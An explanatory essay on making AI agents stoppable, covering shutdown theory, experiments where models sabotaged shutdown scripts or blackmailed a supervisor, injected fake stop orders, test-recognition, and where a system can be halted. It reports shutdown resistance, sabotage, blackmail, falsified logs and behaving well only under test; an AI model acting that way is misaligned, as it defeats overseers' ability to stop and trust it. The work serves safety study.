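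Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. In any situation where the human should expect to do worse by letting the agent continue than by shutting it down, vigilance means that she requests a shutdown and obedience means that she gets one, so her expected value is that of a shutdown. In every other situation, letting the agent continue is at least as good as a shutdown. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U₍S=0₎], and by caution the right-hand side is at least 0. Without caution, she would still do no worse than if the agent had shut down, but the agent might have made shutting down disastrous.

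Shutdown instructability is a property of an agent paired with a particular human. The same instance may be shutdown instructable with an engineer who reads every log entry but not with one who is watching all 200 instances at three in the morning. A person with almost no information can be vigilant only by requesting shutdowns very often, while better information lets her make fewer unnecessary requests. Anyone who certifies a system as shutdown instructable should therefore specify who will oversee it and what that person will be able to see.

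The definition covers behaviour, while Soares and colleagues forbid *attempts* to manipulate, which depend on intention. Carey and Everitt consider behaviour easier to test because a tester needs no access to the agent's internals. But they acknowledge that the definition allows some manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more compute, and a vigilant human would still let it run because the overall result was good.

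Vigilance and caution are also hard to implement because both depend on the human's true utility function. If developers could write that function down, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need to give it orders. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, tools that detect lying, and penalties that favour small or reversible effects. None is likely to ensure vigilance with probability 1. A practical standard can keep the obedience condition roughly as written, but it needs measurable substitutes for vigilance and caution, such as a deadline for reporting faults or a drill in which the firm stops an instance mid-task.

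### Why shutting down at the right time is not enough

Constant supervision takes a lot of effort, so one might prefer an agent that works out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down with certainty whenever the human should expect to be better off if it did, whether or not she requests it. A shutdown-aligned agent that is also cautious is beneficial.

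A manipulative chatbot can satisfy this definition. Suppose it talks all users into requesting the opposite of what suits them, then does the opposite of what they request. The conversation continues for users who enjoy it and the chatbot shuts down for the others, so the average is again 1/2. Now suppose a user comes to care only about whether the chatbot obeys. It still does the opposite of what they request, which gives them −1, whereas shutting down would have given them 0.

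Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive if the human would do at least as well with it as with a shutdown, even if her values and requests changed, as long as she remained vigilant. Shutdown alignment doesn't guarantee non-obstruction. It may be a welcome addition for the 200 instances overnight, but it doesn't show that anyone can stop them.

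### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took another approach in 2017. Their agent's only goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what those preferences are. In their off-switch game, the agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off (as described in Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, 2025).

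Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off yields 0. If the human never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent has a reason to keep its off-switch working because her decision gives it information it lacks.

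Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 when e = 0.4. At any higher error rate, the agent does better by ignoring her. The threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to an infallible human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
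|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

In each row, the agent does better by deferring to the human only while she is less likely to err than the action is to be bad. As the agent learns her preferences, it therefore has less and less reason to let her stop it. That is fine if it has learned them correctly, but the off-switch matters most when it hasn't.

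Carey and Everitt illustrate the danger with an agent that can distort a person's report of what she wants and then decode the distorted version. The agent does very well if its model of the distortion is right. If the model is wrong, she gets −2/3, whereas an agent that simply listened and obeyed would have given her 2/3.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is imperfectly rational, the agent remains under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. They also describe a complication that arises when developers train language models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. If a person finds the answers incomparable but has to choose, she may choose differently next time. The agent then sees her as irrational and has less reason to defer to her.

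*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to cases where the human and the AI each have private information, and finds that giving either one more information can make the AI either more or less likely to defer. The original game explains why an agent might accept a stop order, but it doesn't require the agent to obey one.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult. Roughly, and under conditions that look innocuous:

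1. An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press.
2. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will pay more.

An agent that values staying on more than shutting down has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. Suppose it values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is an even chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone then has an expected value of 7. Reducing the chance of a press to one in ten raises the expected value to 9.4, so the agent will do that if it can.

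The second theorem can be derived informally. Suppose an instance can fix from zero to five bugs before it shuts down, and can shut down either tonight or next week. To be useful, it must prefer fixing more bugs to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Suppose it is also indifferent between fixing three bugs by tonight and four by next week. Because it prefers five by next week to four by next week, it must also prefer five by next week to three by tonight. It can therefore be indifferent between each outcome for tonight and at most one outcome for next week, which allows indifference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a preference about when it shuts down, and by the first theorem it will act on that preference if it can influence the button.

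### Incomplete preferences

The derivation assumes that the instance either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone who can't decide between teaching and nursing will probably still be undecided if the nursing job pays £10 more. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra £10 would have made her prefer nursing. Decision theorists call preferences like hers incomplete.

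Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers fixing five bugs by tonight to fixing four by tonight, but has no preference between any outcome tonight and any outcome next week. Blocking a shutdown button takes effort, which reduces the work the agent can do in a history of any given length, so blocking is the worse option in the only comparisons the agent makes.

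Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents in this way in 2026. In their small grid worlds, an agent collects coins and can press a button that lengthens the game. They scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the game has length l, and is highest when the agent brings about every possible length equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a game of a given length, averaged over the lengths it brings about. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

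Thorstad objects that this kind of usefulness can hide a large loss. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game ten. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets ten. The neutral agent still has a perfect usefulness score, and the loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, and he reads them as giving up some competence for shutdown behaviour. The trade may suit the firm, which would rather decide for itself how long an instance runs. A more awkward problem, shared with utility indifference, is that an agent with no preference about when it stops has no reason to spend effort repairing its off-switch.

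### Whether a stop order changes the agent's preferences

Thorstad's other objection is that the first theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop, and a request may change that preference. His dog prefers eating something disgusting off the ground to leaving it, but drops it when told to. A request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and if the agent cares about people's wishes, ignoring a request is worse than staying on when nobody has made one.

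Thornley replies that we don't know how to make agents that always do what we want, and that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering with buttons. Thorstad answers that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him, and that an agent can likewise fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that AI systems would resist a stop order in a catastrophe. His argument is less reassuring for ordinary stops. Its evidential part works as it does in the off-switch game, so it fails when the agent has little confidence in the person giving the order. An engineer who halts an instance over some log files is not warning it of a catastrophe, and she needs it to stop even if it has good evidence that she is mistaken.

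Thorstad also drops the requirement that the agent not try to cause a shutdown request, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems sensible for less serious harms too. If an agent finds that it has been deleting the wrong files, it should tell the engineer, even though she will probably stop it. A definition could prohibit deceiving or pressuring people into a shutdown and still permit honest reports.

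### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose that complying with a stop command should outrank every task. Their agent must never block a shutdown the human has ordered or cause one she hasn't. They also require the agent's preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutdown, so its utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term.

The obvious design, a fixed bonus for following the human's instructions about shutdown, can fail because any finite bonus may be too small. If compliance is worth 100 and each repair is worth 1, an agent with 150 repairs left gains more by blocking the shutdown command. An infinite bonus creates a different problem. Infinity plus three repairs is no larger than infinity plus one, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer good work to bad.

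Their solution is to keep the two parts separate and compare them in order. The agent first compares options by whether they comply with the command, and considers the task only if they tie. No number of repairs can then outweigh a stop command, and the agent can still rank ordinary work. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by their first letter and then by their second. The "non-Archimedean" in the title refers to the same feature, since in an Archimedean system enough small gains always add up to more than any large one.

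Absolute rules are known to work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a stop command is much clearer than most moral rules, and that people can prepare for its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot takes over when an autopilot shuts off. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on someone having arranged a safe state beforehand.

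The agent may also fail to learn the priority from examples. If the training data don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the agent will learn whichever response is more common. Benavoli and colleagues would therefore build the priority in and let the agent learn only the value of tasks. They leave how to implement this to future work.

They also acknowledge that they don't deal with decisions over time, and that an agent might, as in Thornley's third theorem, accept a loss now to manipulate its button later. This gap is serious because, in their model, the human has already decided whether to order a shutdown when the agent acts. An agent could give such an order absolute priority and still make sure she never had a reason to issue it, for instance by leaving the deleted files out of its report. Lexical priority is a strong form of obedience, but it would need something like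 vigilance alongside it.

### Agents that aim at their own shutdown

One possible way to keep an agent's goals from giving it a reason to avoid shutdown is to make shutdown the goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers might be able to implement this goal with reinforcement learning, and that it avoids some of the dangerous subgoals that other goals produce. They also argue that it creates tripwires, because a system that became able to escape its constraints would use that ability to shut itself down, which would reveal that it had the ability.

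Conitzer develops the idea with an agent that has shutdown as its first goal and useful work as its second. Developers place it inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the agent out of the inner one. A simple, reliable shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox. For example, developers could set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it. If the agent gained unrestricted access to the internet, it could reach its first goal immediately and would have no need to use the access for anything else. Without such abilities, it can't reach the button, so it does the useful work.

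This is a fail-safe against unexpected ability, not a way for people to stop the agent when they choose, and it directly conflicts with Thornley's requirement that the agent not try to cause a shutdown. Many of the objections concern how the agent might go about it:

- It might manipulate people into shutting it down, an objection that Goldstein and Robinson attribute to Soares and colleagues and argue that they can overcome. Conitzer suggests that the inner sandbox open when the agent solves puzzles about what other people are thinking. If the puzzles are easier than manipulation, the agent will reach the button first.
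- It might shut itself down destructively, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Conitzer would specify a quick and graceful shutdown as part of the goal and make the button the easiest route, though he concedes that such goals are hard to specify precisely.
- It might spend all its time looking for a way out. Conitzer expects that developers can arrange matters so that it does better by giving up after a short while.
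- People might come to depend on it before it finally found a way out. He recommends puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a less obvious objection. It considers an agent that comes to treat steps towards its goal as rewarding in themselves. If the goal is shutdown, the agent may stay on to keep taking those steps. Conitzer has no specific answer to this, but he accepts more generally that training may produce an agent that doesn't pursue the goal its developers intended.

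He also sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, mainly to show how much the proof has to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must build and fully evaluate a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger. That system must immediately escape and press the button, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If all these assumptions hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because an earlier one will already have shut itself down and ended the programme.

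The last assumption is about how people respond to shutdowns, and better engineering can't guarantee it. A firm whose instances kept shutting themselves down would lose money, and the cheapest remedy would be to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart them. Conitzer points out that the safeguard would be pointless if the firm did this without first studying what had happened.

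## Testing whether a system allows its own shutdown

The theorems concern agents with specified preferences, and nobody has specified a language model's preferences in that way. A firm that wants to know whether its 200 instances would let an engineer stop them therefore has to try stopping them many times and count the failures. The count depends on how the tester gives the order, what the model's instructions say about shutdown, and what the tester treats as a failure.

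### Sending a message or ending the process

The engineer can send the model a message telling it to stop, which depends on the model's response, or have the surrounding program end the process, which does not. The firm can test the second method much as an electrician tests a circuit breaker, by triggering it and checking that everything downstream has stopped. It also needs to check for the script scheduled to run at two in the morning.

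That check doesn't show how the model responds to a stop. A tester can send the stop message and record what the instance does, or put the shutdown mechanism within the instance's reach and see whether it interferes. Both tests are worth doing because an instance might obey every stop message it receives and still disable the mechanism that delivers them.

An agent's announcement that it has stopped is poor evidence that it has. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents e-mail accounts, a chat service and unrestricted use of a computer, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One agent had published a researcher's name without consent, and under pressure it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it responded each time somebody new addressed it. It had no function for halting its own processing, so even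 a willing agent would have failed to stop.

Some tests assess only what a model writes about shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) prompts a model to confirm that it has no objection to being permanently shut down that night. A second model then grades the reply by its aim rather than its tone, so a polite request for a backup copy counts as resistance. The rubric in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) also fails a model that argues against a shutdown on practical grounds, such as the risks of the transition. That rule would be too strict for the firm's agent. An instance halfway through a database migration should warn the engineer that stopping now will leave the records in two formats. The warning should count as a failure only if it is false or if the instance then continues anyway.

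### How clearly the instructions rank shutdown above the task

In the best-known experiment, the model could interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, whose work Thorstad describes, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request would run a script to shut it down. A run counted as resistance if the model still answered later problems, usually by interfering with the script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. All three date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

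Instructions to allow the shutdown made a large difference, but its size varied by model. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When Grok 4 was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, its resistance fell to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined a close copy of this test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) and concluded that the models were mostly confused about which instruction came first. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several instructions:

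| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Compliance takes precedence over all other instructions, and the way to comply is to request the next problem | 100% |

The 7 per cent needs careful interpretation because the two studies counted failures differently. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at DeepMind counted anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, so a model failed if it tried to submit its answers early. Gemini also failed when it produced no command, which it sometimes did because it treated silence as the way to accept a shutdown.

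A reader of the post objected that the instruction behind the 84 per cent figure was hardly ambiguous, since a person taking a quiz who had been told to let anyone take her pen wouldn't hide it. A reply compared the test to an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end early sounds like part of the game. Another critic argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing, and gave more weight to an explicit order. On that view, a clearer order suppresses the behaviour in one setting but doesn't change the reasoning behind it.

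Palisade has replied that it never claimed to have found a survival motive. It agrees that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behaviour, but points out that some models still resisted even under the strongest instruction. The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. The motive matters for theory, but an engineer has the same trouble stopping an instance that disables its off-switch to survive as one that does so to finish a list of sums.

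The explanation does matter for the remedy. If unclear instructions are the cause, the firm can give all 200 instances a standing instruction that a stop order takes priority over every task, and that says exactly what to do on receiving one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, so the firm would have to test its own wording. It should also test without the instruction, because a subagent may start work from a prompt that omits it.

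Thorstad adds that the experiment involved one task and no significant harm, and that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models. The last point is true only of runs in which the models were told to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three models resisted about nine times in ten, and most people who assign a task to an agent do not mention shutdown.

### How much the model loses by stopping

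In the maths test, a model that allowed itself to be shut down could not finish its task. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda moved the shutdown order to after the model had handed in its answers, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. In another test, they used the clearest instruction but told the models that shutdown would mean being wiped and replaced by a newer model. All three again complied in every run.

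Another 2025 experiment had a different result. Anthropic had Claude 4 read fictional e-mails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The e-mails supplied both a threat and a way to prevent it, and the model had no clear instruction that allowing shutdown took priority. The two tests differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

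A better design changes one thing at a time. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven routine computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one, the agent has to finish some analyses before its machine goes out of service, and can either ask for an extension or subvert the shutdown controls. In some of the other tasks, the shortcut has nothing to do with shutdown, such as taking another team's budget. Each task has eight versions, which vary whether anyone is watching, how clear the rule is, how much is at stake, and whether the official procedure works.

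Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that a shutdown test should include tasks that the model cannot finish if it stops, since telling it that the work is important is a poor substitute.

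In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful request. In scenarios built around a motive to resist shutdown or restrictions, the agents took a risky action 15.8 per cent of the time, against an average of 20.9 per cent over all scenarios. The 15.8 per cent is not a rate of refusing to stop, because the risky actions included deception and breaches of privacy, and an agent could take one without disobeying a stop order. The result is evidence that pressure of this kind leads to misconduct somewhat less often than other pressures do, but the firm cannot use it to estimate how many of its 200 instances would keep running.

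### Results for models of 2026

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test of recent models in *ShutdownMod*. They took a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point, inserted an order to stop, and observed what a model did next. Because the method needs no new tasks, they could test seven models on 150 recordings, with six wordings of the order at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two standard collections of programming tasks, and from SWE-chat, a set of sessions between real developers and their programming agents.

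A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first have a separate program check the order's digital signature. The signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify, so a valid one shows that the order came from the operator, not from text someone had slipped into the model's work.

On average, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The rate varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 0.9 per cent of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat it failed in 6.1 per cent overall, but in 18.2 per cent when the order was a plain request to stop now. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3 per cent of tests in each of the three settings.

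On the two benchmarks, most of the models that failed to stop issued the next command in the task without refusing or asking for more time. A monitor that searched for the word "no" would have missed them. Some models misread the order. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must terminate, it wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. Others carried on after checking the signature and confirming that it was valid, which accounted for 60.8 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat.

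Scoring affects these results too. In 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures for which a reason was recorded, the model agreed to stop, described no unfinished work, and then selected the option to postpone. The model may have misunderstood the menu. This is still a failure for the engineer, but better labels on the options might fix it. Biyani and colleagues also blocked any further commands, so a response that chose to stop shows that the model was willing to stop, but not whether the process would have ended and stayed ended.

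### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone would get a perfect score on all these tests, but it would also let any stranger who could send it a message shut down the firm's service. Perez finds the same two failures in the escalator button. Bystanders may neglect to press it when someone is caught, and a prankster may press it for no reason.

In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it relied on the display name and accepted the impostor as its owner. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that the agent complied with a request to shut down the system, but in a screenshot caption they write only that it began preparing to do so. The agent then deleted the files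 that held its memory and instructions. Another researcher planted a false rule in a document that an agent consulted, and that agent tried to get other agents to shut down.

Biyani and colleagues measured both this failure and its opposite. In some runs without the signature check, they hid an order to halt in a file or query result that the agent had to read for its task. The agent should ignore this order. All the figures below are for Terminal-Bench.

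| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

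Without the check, Fable 5 and Qwen rarely obeyed a planted order but often ignored a genuine one, while Gemini did roughly the reverse. A model that cannot tell planted orders from genuine ones has to either obey some planted orders or ignore some genuine ones, and further training against one error may well increase the other. DeepSeek did fairly well on both kinds of order, so the trade-off isn't exact.

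With the check available, six of the seven models obeyed genuine orders more often on this benchmark. The signature may not explain all of the improvement, because the same change also named a trusted operator to the model and added a reminder to each order. Still, if a definition says only that a system must stop "when told to", a system that stops for an impostor meets it. The definition should require the system to stop on an authenticated order, and a test should include forged orders as well as genuine ones.

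It would be safer for the surrounding program, rather than the model, to authenticate shutdown orders. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for continuing in models' outputs was that the order looked suspicious, but few of the models whose outputs included this reason used the check. If a program verifies the signature and then ends the process, shutdown doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the order. The firm would have to keep the key where the engineer can reach it at any hour, because an order that nobody can authenticate in time won't stop the system.

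### How many runs are enough

Suppose that a fraction p of stops fail, and that each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the firm sees none in 300 runs, it can rule out any failure rate that would have made such luck less than 5 per cent likely. Solving

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.01, so the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of stops fail. A handy approximation for large n is 3/n. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

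The firm stops all 200 instances every day. At a failure rate of one per cent, two of them would fail to stop on an average day, and all 200 would stop on only about one day in seven. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 clean runs cannot show whether it is.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows among 200 daily stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 126 a day |
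| 50 | 5.8% | 12 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days |
| 219,000 | 0.0014% | 1 a year |

The first row is realistic. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each model three times on each version of each task. That is reasonable for comparing conditions across the whole set, but three clean runs in one cell provide almost no information about that cell.

Making runs independent is harder than doing many of them. In the tests without a signature check, Grok 4.6 stopped in all 300 of its runs on SWE-bench, which used 50 tasks with six orders each. If a model's response depends mostly on the task, those runs give little more information than 50 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to nearly 6. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate their margins of error. But resampling a set with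 no failures only produces more sets with no failures, so their interval for Grok runs from 0.0 to 0.0 per cent. The calculation is correct, but a buyer would be badly misled if they took it as a guarantee that Grok will always stop.

The firm's instances aren't independent of one another either, because they share weights. A failure rate of 1 per cent could mean that two of the 200 instances fail to stop each day, which an engineer can deal with by hand. It could also mean that all 200 stop properly on most days but all keep running on three or four days a year, perhaps when a particular customer's instructions reach every one of them. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to vary the circumstances, and should report the worst result for any wording or task next to the overall rate.

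### When the system can recognise a test

This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which the firm will order a shutdown. If the model can tell the tests from the real situations, it may behave differently in each.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini did not comply at once in 16 per cent of runs even when instructed to. In 89 per cent of those runs, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge, so suspecting a test seems to have made the model look worse. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 took risky actions in 21.25 per cent of 400 scenarios when told that its situation was real, and in 18.75 per cent when told that it was simulated. They consider this a meaningful influence, but the difference amounts to ten scenarios and may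 be due to chance, since changing only the randomness setting moved the rate by more than half as much.

Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was above 0.9 for both benchmarks, even before the stop order appeared. For the developers' sessions, it was 0.43 before the order and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. Tests built from a firm's own recorded work were therefore harder for these judges to spot, but the models under test might be better or worse at spotting them.

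Even a slight ability to tell tests from real use can make test results misleading. Suppose a system always stops when it recognises a test and otherwise fails to stop 5 per cent of the time. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, it will fail only one test in 400, and a tester who makes 300 runs has nearly an even chance of seeing no failures. She would then report a failure rate below 1 per cent, but in use ten of the 200 instances would ignore the order every day.

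The firm can reduce this problem by collecting data from its daily stops. These happen 73,000 times a year during real work, and an instance cannot tell a drill from a real stop if the engineer sends the same authenticated order in both. She should then record how long each instance took to stop and whether anything it had started was still running the next morning. Ordinary stops will still not cover the rare case in which an instance has an unusually strong reason to continue.

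Test runs also won't reveal an agent that fails Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition by keeping people from ordering a stop. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would get a perfect score in their test. They also acknowledge that they gave models goals only through instructions, so the results may not carry over to a model that acquired another goal in training. A system that has reason to wait until people aren't watching can behave well until then and pass any number of runs. The firm therefore needs a way to stop the system at a point that the model's commands cannot reach.

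## Listing the points at which a system can be stopped

A system can be stopped wherever ordinary software stands between a model's output and its effects. Perez observes that even output meant to prevent a stop has no effect unless the surrounding program carries it out. Suppose an instance reads that an engineer is about to halt it and outputs a command to delete the stop script. The firm can make the program reject such commands, remove the program's permission to run them, or shut the program down.

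This helps only the people who control the program. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates unrecorded credentials, and supplies the firm with false logs. The firm could end its own program in seconds, but its monitoring gives it no reason to. The developer cannot switch off the agent or the hardware because the licence gives it no operational control over either.

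Perez's claim is true of every program in this story, yet nobody stops the agent. A list of control points therefore has to include who controls each one.

### From the task to the power supply

Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent: the model, its interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. He doesn't claim the list is exhaustive. The table below divides the sites more finely for the firm with 200 instances and adds the job scheduler. The delays are rough estimates for this example, counted from when the holder agrees to act.

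| Control point | Who holds it | What it halts | What it leaves running | Delay | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task or session | The firm | One task | The instance, which takes the next task | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Instance | The firm | One running copy | The other 199, subagents, scheduled jobs | Seconds | Unfinished work |
| Credentials and tools | The firm, its customers, identity services | New access to customers' systems | The instances, and scripts already on customers' servers | Seconds to hours | Anyone who shares the credentials |
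| Access to the model | Whoever serves the model | New output for every agent that uses this service | Commands already issued, copies elsewhere | Seconds to minutes | Every other user of the service |
| Job scheduler | The owner of each server | Jobs set for later | The instances, which can schedule more | Minutes per server | The customer's own jobs, if someone disables the whole scheduler |
| Network links | The firm, the site operator, internet providers | Traffic in and out of a site | Instances on the site, scripts elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Other traffic on the same links |
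| Chip | The site operator | Work on one accelerator | Everything on other chips | Minutes | Other work that needs that chip |
| Data centre | The site operator | Everything in the building | The other site, scripts elsewhere | Minutes to hours | Every tenant |
| Power supply | The site operator, the utility | Everything in the building, once backup power ends | The other site, scripts elsewhere | Minutes on site, perhaps days from the grid | Every tenant, and possibly the logs |

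Revoking an AI agent's credentials may not stop it immediately. Okta, which sells identity-management software, offers a kill switch for AI agents, which an administrator has to operate by hand by disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the authorisation server. The agent can then get no new tokens, which are temporary passes that a service accepts in place of a password. But a token it already holds may work until it expires, unless the service checks for revoked tokens. If the firm's tokens last an hour and the engineer revokes access at 8:00, an instance that renewed its token at 7:59 could go on changing customers' files until 8:59.

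Cutting off one tool may achieve little, because the program may retry, substitute another tool, or route the task through a different channel. Cutting off the model is more thorough, but Perez points out that the program and the tool calls it has already made keep running. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that ending an agent's processes may not be enough. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports the centre's advice that operators may also need to restrict network access and break the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

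Links between agents can be control points too. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez adds this channel to his list. Blocking changes to the repository might have stopped the agents from communicating without halting any of them.

Site operators can already disconnect an accelerator. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes further controls at data centres, including kill switches for chips and limits on the connections between them. However, cutting the power may corrupt the logs an investigator needs to work out what the agent did.

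All these delays begin only after someone has decided to stop the system. OpenAI has tried to speed up this decision. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes them pause the agent if they are still unsure, rather than let it continue until they have proof of a problem.

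### Two published schemes

Feldgoise and colleagues, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, group interventions by level, from physical infrastructure to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has one or more "owners", meaning those with technical control of the kill switch, who may not have developed the technology or own it. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, an owner can block one address or disconnect many at the network level, and can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre at the infrastructure level.

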